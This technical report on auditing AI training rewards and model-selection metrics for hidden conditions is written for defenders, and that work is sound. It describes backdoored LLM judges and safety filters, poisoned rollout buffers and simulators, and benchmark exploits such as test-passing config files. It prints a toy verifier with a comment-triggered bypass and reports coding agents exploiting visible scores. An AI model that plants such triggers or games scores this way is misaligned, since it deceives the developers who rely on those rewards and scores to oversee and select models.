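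Sampling noise cannot explain a disagreement between two scorers on the same saved answers. An auditor who rescored those answers correctly would find 21 disagreements, all in B's favour. If a random fault had affected 21 of the two models' 380 wrong answers, the chance that all 21 were B's would be about one in a million. This rules out random error but not an accidental bug, because B may format its answers in a way that the scorer mishandles.

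With more candidates, the attacker may need fewer false passes. For example, suppose 100 equally good checkpoints each have an expected score of 82%, with independent errors. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 12 items, and the best is on average only four or five items ahead of the second best. The attacker then needs only a handful of false passes to lift the runner-up to the top, compared with about 31 for an average checkpoint.

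### Where the favoured feature comes from

An attacker can supply the feature most directly by submitting a candidate that has it. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built such candidates for public rankings of text, speech and image models. Their training method, TrojanClimb, combines separate objectives for the planted behaviour, general usefulness and the benchmark score. For rankings based on votes between anonymous answers, it also adds a recognisable mark to the model's answers so that the attacker's voters can tell which to support. The study tampered with the candidates but not with the metrics. A backdoored metric could detect the same kind of mark and favour a candidate that was not otherwise competitive.

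Planted candidates have also appeared in practice. The *Leaderboard Integrity Update* from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents, reported that one submitted agent had encrypted solutions stored in its program file. The Terminal-Bench team removed it from the ranking. Another submission included the test files, which its developers said was an accident. Rankings based on votes can also be manipulated without hidden code. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that strategic voting and strategic choices of which models to enter could move models substantially in rankings built from votes on LMArena, a site where users compare answers.

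An attacker without a planted candidate can rely on chance variation among checkpoints. Suppose a hidden bonus grows with how often a model recommends a certain product, and that across 100 checkpoints the bonus varies as much as the honest score and independently of it. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen checkpoint will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on each. Selection on the honest score alone would typically pick a checkpoint 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score and average in how often it recommends the product. If the checkpoints recommend the product in 5% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the hidden bonus raises the chosen checkpoint's expected rate to 6.8%. The gain is modest because one round of selection cannot go beyond the variation that training produced.

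A trigger can have a larger effect when the metric is used to select repeatedly. Early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving, is a mild case. A trigger that deducts a point after a certain step can end the run before a later stage of training removes an unwanted behavior.

In population-based training, developers train many copies of a model at once and regularly replace the weakest with copies of the strongest. Suppose there are 64 models, and each round replaces the bottom quarter with copies of randomly chosen models from the top quarter. Suppose also that a hidden bonus in the metric always lifts any model with a certain feature into the top quarter. One model with the feature becomes, on average, two after one round and 16 after four. Three rounds later, all 64 have it. Because the models also keep training between rounds, each selection has new variation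 to act on. The metric therefore works much like a crude reward, and an auditor should treat it as one.

The same is true when an agent sees its score and can revise its work. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) gave coding agents up to 30 rounds with a public score they could see, and classed 403 of 1,326 runs as exploiting it. This happened in all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents, and more capable agents did it more often. Nobody had planted a trigger, but agents that look for ways to exploit a score could also find one.

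### A judge that recognises a planted mark

The closest published demonstration of a planted trigger in a metric involves a judge model rather than hand-written scoring code. In *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls both the judge and one of the candidate models. The candidate learns to put a trigger in every answer, and the judge learns to give the top score to answers that contain it. A backdoored reward model works similarly, except that its scores are used in training.

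Their main judge was a version of Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, trained on answers with written feedback and scores from 1 to 5. The candidate was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which answered 80 test questions. The researchers tried three triggers: the rare word "cf" at the start of an answer, a Biblical style, and an unusual sentence structure. They poisoned 10% of the judge's training data, with three levels of access:

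- With minimal access, the attacker can put text on websites that developers may later collect, but cannot set its score. The researchers imitated this by adding the trigger to answers that already had the top score.
- With partial access, the attacker is a malicious annotator who writes text and sets scores, but does not decide which examples go into training. The researchers added the trigger to random examples and changed their scores to 5.
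- With full access, the attacker supplies the finished judge and controls everything. The researchers poisoned only examples that had scored below 5, so that the trigger alone accounted for the new score.

| Access | Trigger | Mean score before poisoning | Mean score after | Answers with top score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rare word | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Minimal | Style | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0% |
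| Minimal | Sentence structure | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0% |
| Partial | Rare word | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Partial | Style | 2.38 | 4.62 | 85.0% |
| Partial | Sentence structure | 1.38 | 1.70 | 10.0% |
| Full | Rare word | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |
| Full | Style | 1.77 | 4.00 | 62.5% |
| Full | Sentence structure | 1.77 | 4.71 | 87.5% |

The abstract's claim that web poisoning inflates scores by 20% is based on the rare-word trigger, which added about one point on the five-point scale. The other two triggers slightly lowered the score under web poisoning. All three triggers worked with full access. Full access also worked on judges built from two other models, Qwen and Llama 3, which gave the candidate 4.81 and 4.69 with the rare word.

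In the most extreme case, a second judge would have exposed the attack. The poisoned judge gave the candidate an average score of 4.90, while GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used for comparison, gave it 1.61. A real attacker would more likely start with a good candidate and raise its score by a few tenths of a point, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between judges.

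To measure stealth, Tong and colleagues counted how often the judge and GPT-4o-mini gave a clean answer the same score. They agreed on 42.5% of answers before poisoning. With full access, agreement was 45.0% after poisoning with the rare word and 25.0% after poisoning with the sentence structure, so the trigger that was harder to see in the text did more damage to the judge's scoring of clean answers. Each figure is based on only 80 answers and has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

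The paper's best-known result is that poisoning 1% of the training data triples the candidate's score. The score rises from 1.4 to 4.6 in the main text, but from 2.03 to 4.54, a little more than double, in the detailed appendix table. Agreement on clean answers fell from 45.0% to 22.5% in that table, although the main text describes a drop of about 5%. Poisoning 1% of the data was therefore enough to plant the backdoor, but the backdoor was not stealthy in this run. Agreement did not fall with 10% poisoning and fell to 27.5% with 20%, so there is no simple relationship between the amount of poison and the loss of agreement.

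The attack can also lower a rival model's scores if the rival's developers unknowingly build on parameters that make their model produce the trigger. When the attacker had full access, the poisoned judge gave the lowest score to 96 to 100% of the rival's answers, but 69 to 81% had already received that score before the poisoning.

Some judges choose the better of two answers instead of giving a score. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, the attacker's candidate won 95.0% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, up from 22.5%. With the other two triggers, the win rate fell to 10.0% and 6.25%. Tong and colleagues' general statement that all three triggers work well is therefore true only of judges that give scores.

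Putting the rare word in the question or in the scoring instructions, instead of the answer, also raised the candidate's mean score, to 3.81 and 4.44 respectively. In an ordinary comparison, however, every candidate receives the same questions and instructions, so a trigger there would raise all the scores and leave the ranking roughly unchanged, unless the attacker could add it for only one candidate.

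### Safety filters and document rankers

Tong and colleagues planted the same rare word in two related systems. One was a safety filter, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The paper's figure for how often the poisoned filter passed unsafe text is 89% in the abstract, 82.9% in the introduction and 83.9% in the case study. This report uses the 82.87% in the results table. A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), repeats the 83.9%. According to the table, the filter made this mistake in 45.03% of cases before poisoning, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. Accuracy on clean inputs was 92.72% before poisoning and 92.74% after, so a test without the trigger would not have detected the backdoor.

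The other system was a reranker, a model that orders search results before a language model reads them. After the researchers poisoned 10% of 200,000 training passages, the reranker ranked the document with the trigger first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% in the clean condition.

### Why detection did poorly

The researchers tried three ways to detect triggered answers, including ONION and BKI. ONION looks for words that make a text less predictable to a language model. It flagged 93.75% of the answers with the rare word but also 82.5% of clean answers. For the Biblical style, it flagged 81.25% of both triggered and clean answers. BKI looks for words that cause abrupt changes inside the judge. It detected about half of the answers with the sentence structure but none with the rare word or the style, and it flagged 20% of clean answers. Both methods search for suspicious words,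 but a style does not depend on any single word.

False alarms are a serious problem for a judge because a filter that deletes or rewrites suspicious words changes the style and wording the judge is supposed to assess. Even among candidates that don't exploit the backdoor, the filter may change some outputs more than others.

The third method used a larger language model to check whether the judge's written feedback contradicted its score. The attacker had changed the scores but not the feedback, so a score of 5 might follow critical feedback. The method caught 26.25% of the answers with the rare word and wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean ones, which is worse than guessing. The printed prompt may partly explain this result. Its instructions call for "yes" if the feedback contradicts the score, but its five worked examples use "yes" for agreement and "no" for contradiction. If the model followed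 the examples, reversing its answers would catch about 74% of the answers with the rare word and wrongly flag 22.5% of clean ones, so the reported result is not enough to reject the method.

### Merging two judges

Tong and colleagues' preferred defence is model merging, which averages the parameters of two models trained from the same starting point:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.5\,\theta_A + 0.5\,\theta_B.$$

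One defence merges a judge that gives scores with one that compares pairs. Developers already do this to get a single judge that can do both, so the defence adds little work. Averaging their parameters is meant to dilute the changes that hold the backdoor while preserving the ability to judge that both models share.

This defense worked very well for scores, even though both judges had been poisoned. In the full-access case, the candidate's mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, no answer received the top score, and agreement on clean answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data lowered the mean score only to 2.79, and putting five sound examples in the judge's prompt lowered it only to 4.65.

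For pairwise comparisons, the merged judge still chose the attacker's candidate 58.8% of the time, down from 95.0% but far above the 22.5% before poisoning. In the minimal-access case, merging increased the rate from 31.2% to 46.2%. The abstract's claim that merging reduces the attack's success to near zero therefore holds only for scores. Merging also needs two judges with the same starting model, and a backdoor in that model would be in both. Other researchers published backdoor attacks aimed at merged models in 2024, so an attacker who expects this defence may be able to prepare for it.

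### Poisoned validation data

An attacker can also change the result of a selection without touching the metric's code or any candidate. MOSHI, an attack from a group at the University of Padua, alters only the validation set, the data on which developers compare candidates. The usual procedure then keeps the model with the lowest error on the altered data. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026), in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, describe how it works. The attacker first chooses a property $m$ that the selected model should have, such as slowness. Each candidate $c$ then gets the weight

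$$\alpha_c = \frac{\max m - m_c}{\max m - \min m},$$

which is 1 for the fastest candidate and 0 for the slowest. A generating network learns to produce validation examples that increase the error of candidates with large weights and have little effect on the others, so the slow models come out ahead.

On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the attack selected a model 3.8 times as slow as the honest choice. When the aim was poor performance on new data, the selected model's error measure was 21 times as high. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the attack had almost no effect, and with full knowledge of the candidates it selected a faster model than the honest choice. On spoken commands, it worsened performance on new data by a factor of 2.3 to 4.1 but again selected faster models when it was meant to select slower ones. *Moshi Moshi?* (Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues,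 2025), an earlier and longer version, reports an average success rate of 75.42%, but results differ greatly between tasks.

This is deliberate sabotage, but there is no dormant trigger, since the altered examples affect every comparison that uses them. The candidate models are trained without tampering, so inspecting the chosen one would not reveal the sabotage. Evaluating all candidates on fresh data would expose a choice that performs badly. To detect sabotage that favors a slow model, an auditor would also have to measure speed and energy use, because accuracy hardly changed in those cases.

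*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a related attack at an earlier stage, in which a supplier writes training records that an automatic selector will score highly. The selector chooses data rather than models, but the attacker again exploits a score without changing the code that computes it.

### Scoring code that passes unsolved tasks

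Hand-written scoring code can have serious flaws that nobody planted. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that uses a coding agent to search benchmarks for ways to score without doing the task. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task, and it reported 219 separate design flaws.

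In SWE-bench, an agent repairs software and the benchmark runs tests on the result. In one exploit, the agent adds a nine-line configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. In WebArena, a test of web navigation, the agent could read the answers from a file. The blogger moogician, one of BenchJack's authors, describes a Terminal-Bench task that requires a fast program written in C. The tests check that the C functions exist but never call them, so empty functions pass if ordinary Python code performs the task.

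For model selection, such a flaw can have the same effect as a trigger. The configuration file is a feature of the candidate that is unrelated to its ability but turns failures into passes. If only one candidate uses it, that candidate wins. Some flaws raise a candidate's score even if it does not look for them. The conference presentation *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists tasks in the benchmark τ-bench that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so a model that gives up easily gains points. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues more generally that a faulty scoring path can produce misleading results without any strategic behaviour, while an exposed answer file does no harm in a run where the agent never uses it.

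Repairing individual flaws often failed. After one round of patches, the original exploits stopped working almost everywhere, but a new search by BenchJack found others. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which kept the agent better separated from the scoring code. Three rounds of patching brought that share below 10% on all four and to zero on two of them.

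Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built SplitBench, which separates the scoring from the agent's code. An isolated environment runs the code and returns only its outputs, and a trusted program outside it compares these with the expected answers. They converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks and prepared 429 attacks on the scoring. The original scorers accepted 230 of these attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. When agents that could read the scoring code attacked the converted tasks, 25% of their attempts still passed, mostly because the original tests were weak.

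SplitBench protects the metric from the candidate but assumes that the metric's author is honest. Houlamy and colleagues state that their check on the trusted program's code guards against mistakes, not against a hostile author. A hidden condition in that program would therefore still work, and the attacker would also benefit because people would trust the result more.

Unintentional defects in a benchmark can also change rankings. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as instructions that did not match the tests and software packages that had changed since the benchmark's release. After the repairs, accuracy rose by more than 10 points in some cases and agents moved by up to three places, although the old and new rankings of 19 agents had a correlation of 0.958. The top agent can change even when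 the correlation is this high. If a hidden condition swapped only the top two of 19 agents, the rank correlation with the correct order would be 0.998.

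## Tracing everything that can change a reward or a score

A reward passes through several pieces of software before it changes a model, as does a score before a team uses it to choose which model to keep. An attacker can put a hidden condition in any of these pieces, so an audit has to start by finding them all.

Suppose a team trains a language model to write Python functions. The team has 8,000 training problems, each with tests hidden from the model. The model writes eight answers to each problem. The verifier, a 60-line file called reward.py, extracts the code from each answer, runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model. The team saves ten checkpoints, and a second file, metric.py, tests each one on 500 held-out problems and selects the checkpoint that solves the most. Both files run their tests through runtests, a small library that another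 group maintains.

### From a coding problem to a parameter change

Tracing the reward backwards works best. The auditor starts at the line that changes the model's parameters, lists the values it uses and follows each one to its source. Someone who starts at reward.py and reads forwards is likely to stop when the file returns a number and miss the half of the stages that come after that.

| Stage | What it does | Who can change it | Record of a change |
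|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Supplies problems and tests, and the sandbox (an isolated container) that runs the answers | Data suppliers, builders of the sandbox | New file hash, if someone kept the old one |
| Wrappers | Build the prompt, cut long answers, set time limits | Training engineers, anyone who edits launch settings | Commit for code, often only a saved command for settings |
| Verifier | Returns 1 or 0 | Owner of reward.py, maintainers of runtests | Commit, new library version |
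| Clipping and normalisation | Limits the reward, compares it with the group | Maintainers of the training framework, engineers who set its options | Framework version, configuration file |
| Rollout buffer | Stores answers and rewards until the update | Framework maintainers, any code in the same process | Framework version, or nothing for a change in memory |
| Policy update | Changes the parameters | Framework maintainers, training engineers | Framework version, logs of each answer's weight |

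Suppose three of the eight answers to one problem pass. Under GRPO, each passing answer gets a weight of 1.29 in the update and each failing one gets −0.77. If a later stage changes one failing answer's reward from 0 to 1, that answer and the three correct ones all get a weight of 1. The update then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each correct one, even though reward.py returned the correct reward every time.

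A setting's name can mislead readers about whether it affects the reward. A search for "clip" in a training framework may find both a limit on the reward and a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an answer. The second kind, which Guo and colleagues set to between 0.8 and 1.2 in their experiments, is unrelated to the size of a reward.

Changes in memory are the hardest to trace. Any package that runs in the same Python process as the training program can replace a function from reward.py, or overwrite a stored reward, without altering a file, so version control shows nothing unusual. The team can detect such changes by sending each answer's identifier and raw reward to a separate machine as soon as the verifier returns, and sending the stored reward again just before normalisation. If the two rewards differ, something changed the reward between those points. The check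 misses code that replaced the verifier itself, since both copies would then be wrong.

### A tampered rollout buffer

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025; published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) presents TrojanentRL, an attack on the rollout buffer itself. The attack leaves the game's own reward code unchanged and replaces the buffer of a common training algorithm with a version that checks for white pixels in the corner of the game's screen. When the pixels are present, the replacement changes the stored data so that an action chosen by the attacker earns more reward. Otherwise it works as a normal buffer.

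The researchers trained agents on six Atari games for 80 million steps each and tampered with 0.020 to 0.025% of the samples, or about 16,000 to 20,000 steps per game. When the trigger was present, the agents took the planted action at least 96% of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23 to 31% of the time in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. The backdoor could still do harm at these lower rates, since the trigger cut the Space Invaders agent's score by 78%. Without the trigger, five of the agents reached 90 to 100% of an untampered agent's score, but the Seaquest agent reached only 76%, which a buyer might well notice.

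Vyas and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives full retraining because a team that retrains with the same buffer repeats the attack, even if it starts from new parameters and a new network design. This is convincing, but they did not test it. Their defence experiments cover only a second attack, which edits the parameters of a finished model. By the same argument, retraining with a clean buffer should produce a clean agent.

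Someone who audited only the reward file would have approved this system. Comparing the rewards that entered the buffer with those that left it would probably have exposed the alteration. If an attacker alters 0.025% of the records, a random sample of 12,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one altered record. Comparing all 80 million records is also feasible, since each comparison is a single subtraction.

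### From ten checkpoints to one

The metric needs its own trace, from the held-out problems to the decision about which checkpoint to keep.

| Stage | What it does | Who can change it | Record of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Supplies 500 problems and their tests | Data team, outside suppliers | New file hash |
| Answer extraction | Finds the code in each reply | Owner of metric.py | Commit |
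| Scoring | Runs the tests | Maintainers of runtests | New library version |
| Aggregation | Turns 500 results into one score | Owner of metric.py | Commit |
| Tie-breaking | Chooses between equal scores | Anyone who names or orders the checkpoint files | Often none |
| Leaderboard | Shows the scores and marks the winner | Anyone with write access | Database log, if the team has switched it on |

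Aggregating results involves deciding which ones to count. Suppose checkpoint A solves 412 of 500 problems, or 82.4%, and checkpoint B solves 405, or 81.0%. Ten of B's failures are programs that ran out of time. If the script excludes time-outs as technical faults, B's score becomes 405 out of 490, or 82.7%, and B ranks above A. A programmer might write that rule in good faith, so the auditor should check whether the specification requires it and whether it applies to every checkpoint.

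If ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 82% and their errors are independent, two or more tie for first place about 9% of the time. Python's `max` function returns the first of several equal entries, so the order of the list decides the winner. If the list is alphabetical, "step-1600" comes before "step-800", and anyone who can rename a checkpoint file can change which one wins a tie without editing any code.

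Both traces lead to runtests, so one edit to that library changes both the reward and the score, even if reward.py and metric.py have different owners and separate reviews. The team could avoid this by writing a second test runner for the metric.

### Clean reward code, backdoored agent

Three published attacks leave the code that computes the reward alone and change what it has to score.

In Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, a malicious simulator occasionally adds a trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent responds with the action the attacker chose, training continues as if the trigger had never appeared. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. Suppose a sensible action earns 1 and a random one earns 0.2 on average. Eight random steps then reduce the agent's total reward by 6.4, so the agent learns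 to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger, even though the reward function has not been tampered with.

Rathbun and colleagues put the trigger in 1% of steps and got agents in three simulated robot tasks to take the planted action in 92 to 99% of triggered states. The backdoor also worked on physical robots, including one that was trained to cross an intersection safely but accelerated into a collision when the trigger was present. The attack can sit in an environment wrapper, where it resembles domain randomisation, a standard technique that varies the simulation to help the policy cope with the real world. The researchers recommend simulators whose code people can read, though they warn that reading the code can miss an attack. In this attack the simulator carries out a different action from the one the agent chose, so an auditor should trace the action going into the simulator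 as well as the reward coming out.

In games and driving simulations, developers often train an agent against one they have downloaded. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, built a malicious training partner that makes only legal moves. It usually plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger. If the opponent responds with the planted sequence of moves, the partner starts losing on purpose. This raises the opponent's reward, so the opponent learns to repeat the sequence.

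The partner began a trigger with a probability of 3%. The attack's success rate ranged from 31% for one agent playing Pong to 91% for one playing Boxing, and networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable. Liu and colleagues report that training curves looked normal, but one Pong agent's score against an ordinary opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3. Another 128,000 steps of training against ordinary opponents reduced the success rate in a third game, Surround, only from 83.2% to 69.5%. An auditor can look for control code in the malicious partner. A neural network alone is not enough, because the partner must keep track of its own rewards and switch between behaviours.

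The third route is the training questions, which Guo and colleagues poisoned in the experiment mentioned earlier. They wrote 200 questions for which answers that solved the checkable task also tended to contain unsafe material. The verifier correctly rewarded the solutions, and the model learned the unsafe behaviour along with them. Averaged over five models and three kinds of task, the backdoored models complied with 69% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, compared with 15% for models trained on clean questions. The backdoored models' scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

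These triggers are long instructions, which Guo and colleagues concede makes them easier to detect, so it is worth reading some of the questions. With 200 of the 8,200 questions poisoned, a random sample of 120 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, although the reader still has to recognise it.

In the coding example, the sandbox takes the place of the simulator, and the 8,000 problems could be poisoned. There is no training partner, but a second model added to play the user would be one. A code audit can list these components and record which versions the team used, but it cannot show that they are harmless.

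### Pinning the code that runs

The code that an auditor reads must also be the code that ran. Two attacks in 2026 on LiteLLM, a widely used library that passes requests to many language model providers, show how the two can differ. A team might use LiteLLM to call a judge. The attacks show that attackers can get their own code onto the machines of teams that build AI systems. They are not evidence that anyone has planted a reward backdoor outside research, because the attackers were after credentials and the published accounts do not mention a changed reward or score.

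On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python users download packages. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, both contained code that was missing from the project's public repository, so nobody could have found it there. One version ran its code whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Such code could replace a verifier's functions in memory without the verifier importing the library. An auditor therefore needs a list of everything installed on the training machine, not only what reward.py imports.

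Pinning means fixing the exact version of every package, which keeps new releases out of the next run. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that quotes the project, states that the March attack did not affect customers who ran the official container image, because that image pins its packages.

However, someone can attach an existing version name to different code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the March attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process downloaded without a pinned version. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers had pointed 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's add-on for automated builds at malicious code. A team that had pinned the add-on to one of those tags would still have run that code.

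Pinning by hash prevents this. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and for practical purposes any change to the file changes the hash. Hashes also help when different builds share a version number for innocent reasons. According to the release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.99.0*, for example, the PyPI package and the container image came from different commits. But a hash can only show that a file is the same as before, so a team that pins a malicious file will install it in every run.

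### A valid signature on malicious code

A digital signature shows that a package came from the holder of a particular key. After March, LiteLLM began signing its container images and tightened its release process. On 21 October, in LiteLLM's words, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0. The signature was valid because the attackers had taken control of the signing process.

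The attackers pointed the pipeline at a repository called Berri-AI instead of the real BerriAI, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* points out that the official source code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware. An auditor therefore could not have found it by reading that code.

A reproducible build addresses this gap by always turning the same source code into exactly the same files, so an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes. If LiteLLM's build had been reproducible, anyone who rebuilt version 1.107.0 from the official source would have got a package that differed from the published one. The comparison can't reveal a hidden condition in the source itself, because both builds would contain it, so someone still has to read the code.

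### Two approvals from one attacker

Two-person review makes it harder for one programmer to add a hidden condition to reward.py, if the second person reads the change. It also assumes that different people control the two accounts. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used one engineer's account to change the pipeline and start the release, a second to approve it, and a third to delete the records of the run. The team had previously required approval from an account tied to one device, but had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could publish, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

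Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the break-in back to a master key committed to a public repository in May. The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. In October, the attacker used the key to obtain an access token belonging to the organisation's owner, which gave access to all of the organisation's repositories.

This matters for another common control, giving the reward and the metric separate owners so that nobody can alter both and make a false reward agree with a false score. This separation fails if one administrator's account can write to both repositories, or if both files depend on a shared library such as runtests. A shared build system is another weakness, and LiteLLM named one among the main causes of the March attack. An auditor should ask who can technically change each file, since a list of official owners may leave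 out administrators and automated accounts. The logs of changes and approvals should be stored where none of those accounts can delete them.

### Rerunning on a clean machine

A training machine accumulates software that no file in the repository mentions, such as startup scripts, local edits and packages installed by hand. The security firm Sonatype told victims of the March attack that rebuilding from a known clean state might be safest, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Rebuilding is also useful in an audit, where the auditor sets up a new machine from the pinned list and repeats the calculation there.

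Repeating the whole training run is expensive and rarely gives identical parameters, because small differences in timing and rounding accumulate. A better check is to run reward.py and metric.py again on the saved answers and compare each result with the original. In the coding example, the results should match exactly, except for programs that finish close to the time limit. Any other mismatch means that something on the old machine affected the result or that the saved records are wrong.

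If the results agree, the old machine itself probably did not alter these rewards and scores. The pinned packages could still be compromised, since a clean machine that installs the same tampered copy of runtests will produce the same errors. The rerun also skips the rollout buffer, so the auditor still has to compare the verifier's rewards with those used in the policy update.

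## Reading reward and metric code for hidden conditions

Once auditors know which files ran, they can decide what the returned number is allowed to depend on, then read the code for anything else that affects it. This works better than reading from top to bottom in search of something odd, because reward code is full of harmless special cases that look odd.

### The list of allowed inputs

Before opening the code, the auditor uses the specification to list the inputs that may affect the reward. For the coding verifier described earlier, these are the program in the model's answer, the tests for that problem and the time limit. Each entry also needs a note on how it may affect the reward. The program, for example, may affect it only through its test results. Without that note, the list would allow the reward to depend on anything in the answer, including a comment.

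The list for metric.py also includes the rule for combining the 500 results. A checkpoint's name may appear beside its score but must not affect the score.

The auditor then works backwards from every `return` statement and writes down each input that affects the returned number. Any input that is not on the list of expected inputs needs an explanation, and often has a good one.

| Input | Possible honest reason | Hard to explain |
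|---|---|---|
| Model name | Models mark the end of their code differently | One model has an easier pass rule |
| Item identifier | Some problems have several right outputs | Certain problems skip the tests |
| Clock | Enforcing the time limit | A comparison with a calendar date |
| Step counter | A formatting bonus that fades during training | A rule that starts at one particular step |
| Machine name | Finding the local copy of the tests | The same answer scores differently elsewhere |
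| Environment variable | Setting how many tests run in parallel | A setting that turns failures into passes |
| File contents | Loading the tests | A file that the tested program can overwrite |

Even when code has a good reason to read an input, the auditor still has to check whether that input should be allowed to change the score. For example, using the machine name to find a folder is harmless only if the folder contains the same tests on every machine, so the auditor has to check the folder too. An explanation in an old commit message or design note is stronger evidence than one the programmer gives during the audit.

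### A verifier in twenty lines

This shortened version of reward.py contains a toy hidden condition.

```python
 1  import re
 2  from runtests import count_failures
 3
 4  def extract(answer):
 5      found = re.search(r"BEGIN\n(.*?)\nEND", answer, re.S)
 6      return found.group(1) if found else ""
 7
 8  def reward(answer, tests, log, limit=10):
 9      code = extract(answer)
10      lines = code.splitlines()
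11      notes = [s for s in lines if s.startswith("#")]
12      size = len(lines) - len(notes)
13      share = len(notes) / max(len(lines), 1)
14      log.write(f"size {size}, comments {share:.0%}\n")
15      failures = count_failures(code, tests, limit)
16      log.write(f"{failures} of {len(tests)} tests failed\n")
17      pending = len(tests)
18      if "# checked" in notes:
19          pending = 0
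20      return int(min(failures, pending) == 0)
```

Besides rewarding code that passes every test, the function returns 1 for any code that contains the line `# checked`, however many tests fail. Working backwards from the last line exposes this:

- Line 20 returns a number that depends on `failures` and `pending`.
- Line 15 computes `failures` from the code, the tests and the time limit, which are all on the list. It does so with a function from runtests, so the auditor has to read that function in the same way.
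- Line 17 sets `pending` to the number of tests, which is also allowed.
- Line 19 changes `pending` to 0, but only if the condition on line 18 holds, so the reward depends on that condition too.
- Line 18 looks for a particular comment in `notes`, which line 11 fills with the comment lines of the answer.
- Lines 10 and 9 and the function `extract` connect `notes` to the answer.

Lines 12, 13, 14 and 16 do not affect the returned number, provided that `log.write` only writes to a log. After the auditor crosses out these lines, the remaining code still needs `notes`, which on a first reading seems to exist only for the log. The answer can therefore affect the reward through its comments as well as through the tests, and the specification does not allow comments to affect the reward.

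The number of failures can never exceed the number of tests, so without the comment, `min(failures, pending)` always equals `failures`. Line 17 only serves to give line 19 something to change.

### Conditions without an "if"

Searching for the word `if` would have found line 18, but a condition can take other forms in Python.

If an exception handler in a reward function contains `return 1`, any answer that causes an error in the code it covers passes. A reviewer should check what the function returns after every `except`, and look for a `return` inside a `finally` block, which overrides any earlier return value.

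Values that persist between calls can make the reward depend on history. The signs are the `global` keyword, counters defined outside the function, and caches. A cache can be a legitimate way to save time, but its key must include everything the result depends on. If the key is only the problem's identifier, one correct answer makes all later answers to that problem pass.

Default arguments, such as `limit=10` on line 8, apply when the caller leaves a value out. Python computes a default once, when it defines the function, so all calls that use a default like `seen={}` share one dictionary. This is another way to keep values between calls. The reviewer also has to check what each caller passes, since a default that looks right may never apply.

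Another module can replace a function when that module is imported. If it assigns a new function to `runtests.count_failures` before line 2 runs, reward.py imports the replacement. Signs of this include calls to `setattr`, assignments to a name inside another module, and unused imports, which may be there only for their side effects.

Some files contain code that nobody can read as text. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, explain that pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. Compiled libraries also lack readable source. Quesma's *We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which language models search compiled server programs for planted backdoors. According to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro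 located 49% of them but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs, while a version of GPT-5.2 found 46% without any false alarms. Because both models missed more than half of the backdoors, a reviewer should ask for a compiled library's source and rebuild it. For pickle files, the reviewer should have the team store the data as plain text instead.

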